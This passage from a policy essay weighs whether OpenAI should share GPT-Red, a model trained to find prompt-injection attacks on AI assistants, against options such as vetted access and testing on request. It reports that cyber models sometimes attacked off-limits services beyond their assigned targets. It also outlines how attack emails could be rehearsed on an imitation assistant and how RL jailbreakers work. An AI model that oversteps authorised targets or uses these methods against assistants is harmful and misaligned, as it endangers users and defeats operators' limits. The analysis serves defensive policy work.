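A company can keep a secret and still let people check parts of it later. For each finding, Anthropic's ledger gives a hash, a code computed from the details that would change if they were altered. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. OpenAI could publish hashes of GPT-Red's successful attacks and reveal the attacks when it retires the models they work on. This would prove that OpenAI had the attacks when it said it did, though it wouldn't show how many failures it had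 left out.

Outsiders also find weaknesses themselves, often in more than one company's models. One template from the 2025 contest worked on nine models. If its inventor had told only one developer, users of the other developers' models would have stayed exposed. A shared place to report weaknesses could help, and CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) mentions the launch of FLARE-AI, a crowdsourced platform that aims to improve transparency through a centralised system. But a reporting system can only share the weaknesses people find, and outsiders have to look for them without GPT-Red.

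### Motives other than safety

Secrecy also suits OpenAI's business. The company advertises GPT-5.6 Sol as its most robust model against prompt injection, and a competitor with access to GPT-Red could catch up by training against it. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's model, separates the question of whether secrecy makes a system safer from whether it helps a firm beat its competitors. For GPT-Red, both considerations favour secrecy, so nobody can tell from the decision which mattered more. OpenAI did publish its training method, which it would be unlikely to have done if it cared only about its lead.

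Critics may also suspect that OpenAI is hiding embarrassing results. This is harder to dismiss for unpublished results, because outsiders would have no way of knowing if a newer attacker could easily break GPT-6 Astra. The published results don't support the suspicion very well. OpenAI announced that GPT-Red had broken every earlier GPT-5 model, and releasing GPT-Red would probably embarrass competitors more than OpenAI, because their models have never trained against it.

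A company that describes a dangerous tool but shows it to nobody also gets publicity without scrutiny. OpenAI, for example, got headlines about an "AI super-hacker". Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, wondered whether Glasswing was an "overhyped marketing campaign", since Anthropic had announced thousands of serious flaws and shown little evidence. He tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. This is weaker evidence of hype than it looks, because telling maintainers first is meant to keep attackers from using the flaws.

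If releasing GPT-Red would lead to more break-ins, OpenAI is right to withhold it, even if its managers care only about sales. But a selfish motive is a reason to give less weight to claims that rest on OpenAI's word alone, such as how hard GPT-Red would be to copy.

Publishing GPT-Red would let people check OpenAI's figures, but it might also ruin GPT-Red as a test. If every developer trained against it, every model would score well, and a high score would mainly reflect that training. Attackers could also use the public copy to look for attacks that it never tries. Shevlane and Dafoe describe something similar with Grover, a fake-news generator that researchers built together with a detector. When the researchers filtered out the articles that the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect.

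This is a good reason not to rely on a public attacker, but OpenAI's private one has the same problem. OpenAI has already trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so GPT-Red is no longer a fair test of OpenAI's own models. It would be a fairer test of Claude or Gemini, but their developers can't run it, and OpenAI has no duty to protect those models. A fair comparison of all three companies' models needs an attacker that none of the companies has trained against, held by someone outside them.

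## Ways to share a tool short of open release

The fourth premise of the case for withholding is that no arrangement between secrecy and open release would work better. Developers have tried several such arrangements, which differ in who runs the tool, which systems it attacks and who sees the results.

| Option | Who runs the tool | On which targets | Who sees the results | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
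| Internal use | Its developer | The developer's own systems | The developer | GPT-Red on OpenAI's models |
| Internal use with reports | Its developer | Some outside systems too | The developer and the affected company | GPT-Red on the vending machine |
| Testing on request | Its developer | Systems whose owners ask | The developer and the owner | Anthropic's OSS Scanner |
| Vetted access | People and organisations the developer has checked | Systems they have permission to test | The user, and the developer through monitoring | GPT-6 Cyber |
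| Staged release | A group that grows over time | Fewer limits at each stage | Whoever runs it | GPT-2 |
| Open release | Anyone | Anything | Whoever runs it | garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo |

OSS Scanner and GPT-6 Cyber look for flaws in ordinary software, and GPT-2 only wrote text, so these examples are imperfect guides to a tool that attacks AI systems. The next table gives a rough judgement of how each option would work for GPT-Red.

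| Option | Keeps it from attackers? | Reaches small defenders? | Can outsiders check claims? | Who decides on access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, unless someone steals it | No | No | OpenAI |
| Internal use with reports | Yes, unless someone steals it | Only those OpenAI picks | Only the reported flaws | OpenAI |
| Testing on request | Mostly | Yes, if the price is low | Partly | OpenAI or an outside body |
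| Vetted access | Partly | Some of them | Approved users can | OpenAI, perhaps with a government |
| Staged release | Until the last stage | Late | Late | OpenAI, until someone builds a copy |
| Open release | No | Yes, if they can afford to run it | Yes | Nobody |

OpenAI already withholds some red-teaming tools and openly releases others. It now owns Promptfoo, which is still free under an open licence, according to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026). But Promptfoo is a framework for running tests, so publishing it helps attackers much less than publishing a trained attacker model would.

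### Reporting more flaws

The vending machine is the only outside product OpenAI is known to have attacked with GPT-Red. Privately reporting the flaws it found helped Andon Labs without giving thieves information they could use.

OpenAI could do more of this without sharing the tool. It needs permission to attack someone else's live product, but it can download an open-weight model and attack its own copy. It could then send the developer the attacks that worked, in time for the next version. The cost would be modest, because GPT-Red is already trained. However, OpenAI would choose which developers to help, and some of them compete with it.

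### GPT-2 and release in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with outside researchers to study how people might misuse the model and how to detect text it generated. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

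That outcome is hard to interpret. The caution may have been unnecessary, or GPT-2 may have written too badly to interest a fraudster. The months of waiting also gave limited evidence about the full model, since a small version can be harmless when a large one isn't. It is clearer that OpenAI did not fully control when others could get the model. The two students at Brown published their copy of the largest version in August, so OpenAI's nine-month delay lasted only about six months in practice.

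More recent staged releases have kept the model on the company's servers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of Claude Mythos, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June it made a version called Fable 5 available to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers in Fable's place on some sensitive topics, which happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In August OpenAI delayed Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It released the model in September. A company that finds a problem at one of these stages can withdraw the model, which OpenAI could not have done with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

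A staged release of GPT-Red would start with vetted access and end with publication of the weights. OpenAI could hold back the weights until most products can resist GPT-Red's attacks. But GPT-Red is a retrained GPT-5.5 that kept its coding skills, and resistance to prompt injection doesn't protect anyone from misuse of those skills. Publishing old attacks on models that are no longer in use would be a safer last stage.

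### Publishing the method and holding back the attacks

Researchers who build an attacker often publish how it works but only a few of the attacks it found. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose among five ways of rewriting a jailbreak, such as shortening it or combining it with another, and a helper model did the rewriting. The paper gives the reward formulas, the settings and the helper's instructions, but reproduces only one successful jailbreak. On one of the four small open-weight models tested, the attacker raised the measured success rate from 16% for plain harmful requests to 63%.

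Holding back the other jailbreaks would stop people who only want something to paste into a chatbot, but it would do little to stop a determined reader, who could rebuild the attacker on modest hardware and produce new ones. Withholding them also makes the results harder to check. Mohammedalamen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it resembled a reference answer and contained no words of refusal. They acknowledge that some of the reference answers may themselves be refusals, which could inflate the success rate. A reader with all the replies could find out how often that happened.

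Wallace and colleagues did something similar with GPT-Red, but the main thing they withheld was the model itself, which is very expensive to replace. Partial publication protects people for about as long as it takes someone to rebuild the missing parts, which may be a weekend for the small jailbreaker and a year or more for GPT-Red.

### What approved users get

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell restricted models to customers they have checked. These models search ordinary software for flaws and write exploits for them.

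OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training, on 5 November 2026. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that researchers used the model to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

OpenAI provides access through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and uses general models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and other work that imitates an attacker, and uses the specialised models. GPT-6 Cyber went first to a select group of Red customers, with the rest to follow within weeks. By default, customers can use it through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved networks, according to Riley (2026), in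 *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out the general terms for access. Both individuals and organisations can apply if they are authorised to do the work. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements from them. Since September, every individual account has also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents someone from logging in with a stolen password alone.

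The level of access strongly affects which requests a model will complete. In August OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced attacks, such as getting round a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Daybreak Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model of the time, completed 95.0%. A penetration tester with only Blue access would therefore gain very little on this kind of work.

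In May OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked even trusted users from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. But the model often can't identify whose system is involved. In one example OpenAI published in August, GPT-5.6-Cyber did not refuse a request for a program that gets past a Mac's password store and decrypts a browser's saved cookies. A tester might run that program on a client's laptop, but a thief might run it on a stranger's, so OpenAI has to rely on knowing who the customer is.

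Anthropic divides access differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security work, all of which include Mythos. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*, gives the conditions:

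- Defensive access is for public bodies, companies and universities that watch over networks or analyse flaws.
- Red-team access adds penetration testing and simulated attacks, but Anthropic still restricts work that could cause large-scale damage.
- Special access is for a few organisations that test the protection of critical systems such as power grids, air traffic and payments between banks. Members of Project Glasswing moved to this level automatically, and Anthropic vets new applicants together with the US government.

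Privacy is part of what customers give up under this arrangement, which LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes as closer monitoring in exchange for models without their filters.

These programmes have an advantage over Cobalt Strike, whose customers ran the program on their own computers, where criminals could copy it. Users of GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos never receive the weights, and the company can close an account it distrusts. Unauthorised people could still gain access to an account. If each of 150 organisations had a 0.5% chance of such a breach in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 53%. The damage would depend on how quickly the company noticed.

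Vetted access also lets some outsiders check a developer's claims. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks. Irregular, a security laboratory that tested both, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular works with OpenAI and depends on it for access, so it isn't fully independent, but its comparison was less favorable to GPT-6 Cyber than OpenAI's. A laboratory like this could run GPT-Red on OpenAI's servers to check the 84% figure, and it is hard to see a safety reason against that.

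### When the target is an AI system

Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos wouldn't work for GPT-Red, which would have no purpose if it refused to write attacks.

Misuse of GPT-Red would also be harder to monitor than misuse of GPT-6 Cyber. An attacker who uses GPT-6 Cyber to carry out a whole break-in has to point it at the victim's computers, and OpenAI may notice. With GPT-Red, the attacker needs only the text of an email. They could develop it on an imitation of Mara's assistant, which would look to OpenAI like a normal test, then copy it and send it to her from an ordinary account.

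OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems its user has named. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task and surrounded the target with other services that were easy to break into but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in about one in 1,400 runs (0.07%), compared with one in 18 for its predecessor. Similar training would make GPT-Red safer to lend out, since it too can run programs. But the training only keeps the model from straying beyond the named systems, so it wouldn't stop a dishonest customer from naming a system they have no permission to attack.

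Permission is also more complicated for AI products. Mara's employer can allow a test of her assistant, but the model inside it may belong to another company and be used in thousands of other products. An attack that works on Mara's assistant may also work on many of those products. Flaws in shared software raise the same problem, but they are usually quicker to fix.

Few organisations would need GPT-Red itself, because only companies that train models can make full use of thousands of attacks. OpenAI could therefore check each company carefully. But most of them are its competitors, so OpenAI would be deciding whether rival products become safer, and it could always cite caution as its reason for refusing.

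### Large firms first

A common objection to vetting is that it favours large, well-connected companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that restricted access protects businesses that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on can't afford them. He accepts that a head start for some defenders is welcome, but objects that independent maintainers are affected by tools they can't use.

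He names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks as early users. Mozilla makes open-source software, but it is an organization, not a lone volunteer. OpenAI's terms allow individuals to apply, and in November the company gave more individual researchers early access to Astra for defensive work. Those researchers still had to wait for GPT-6 Cyber, and they might not have qualified for it.

A second reply is that small defenders can benefit indirectly. OpenAI lets approved partners use its restricted models on behalf of organisations that have no AI security programme of their own. That could suit Mara's employer, but it would still have to pay the partner, and OpenAI decides which companies become partners. The same objection then applies to small security firms that OpenAI doesn't approve.

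The most convincing reply is that many maintainers need repairs more than they need a tool. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which regularly scans open-source projects that sign up, free of charge. TestingCatalog reports that more than 30 projects, including Python and the data-transfer program cURL, have joined a similar OpenAI scheme, Patch the Planet. This scheme goes further, as engineers from the security company Trail of Bits remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings and write patches before the maintainers see the final work. For a volunteer with a pile of unread reports, this help is more useful than access to GPT-6 Cyber. Project Glasswing found over 129,000 flaws between April and July, but Anthropic concedes that it hasn't yet reduced the risk enough.

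This reply is weaker for AI products. Anyone can scan Python's code because it is public, but people outside Mara's office can't see which tools her assistant is connected to or what it is allowed to send. A scheme that helps small businesses with their AI agents therefore has to let them request that help.

### Running the tool for people who ask

If OpenAI offered testing on request, Mara's employer would give it access to a copy of the assistant with an inbox of invented emails. OpenAI would run GPT-Red against the copy and report what went wrong. GPT-Red's weights and most of the attacks would stay at OpenAI.

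Tests of this kind already exist for AI systems. In July 2025 a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's assistant for doing tasks online. According to OpenAI, the team had early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version. OpenAI could learn about the agent's weaknesses without having the team's expertise in-house. Businesses can also buy automated tests. Agent Security Index lists six commercial services, but only one publishes its prices, with standard plans ranging from free to $1,499 a month.

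The main risk is that a customer could build an imitation of someone else's assistant, submit it as their own and receive attacks that work on the original. Attacks rehearsed on a simulated vending machine did work on the real one. OpenAI could require proof that the customer runs the product. It could also describe the weakness without giving the exact wording of the attacks, for example by reporting that the assistant will send files to an outside address when a message appears to come from an official.

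That description would be enough for most businesses, because their best remedy is a limit set in ordinary code. Companies that train models would need the actual attacks. OpenAI could share these with a short list of vetted developers, giving each developer only the attacks that worked on its own model.

OpenAI would still decide whose product to test, and might test competitors' products last. An outside body such as CAISI could choose instead, or run GPT-Red through a secure connection and publish results for several companies' models. Publishing only the success rates would let outsiders check OpenAI's claims without giving thieves a working attack email. A government body might favour its own country's firms, but it would have less interest than OpenAI in which company sells the most AI.

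The service would take staff time and computing power, and OpenAI would have to start small, but these limits don't justify offering nothing. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red internal to keep its abilities away from hostile people. That is a reason not to hand over the model, but a much weaker reason not to run it for others. The fourth premise fails unless OpenAI can show that people posing as legitimate customers would be hard to catch.
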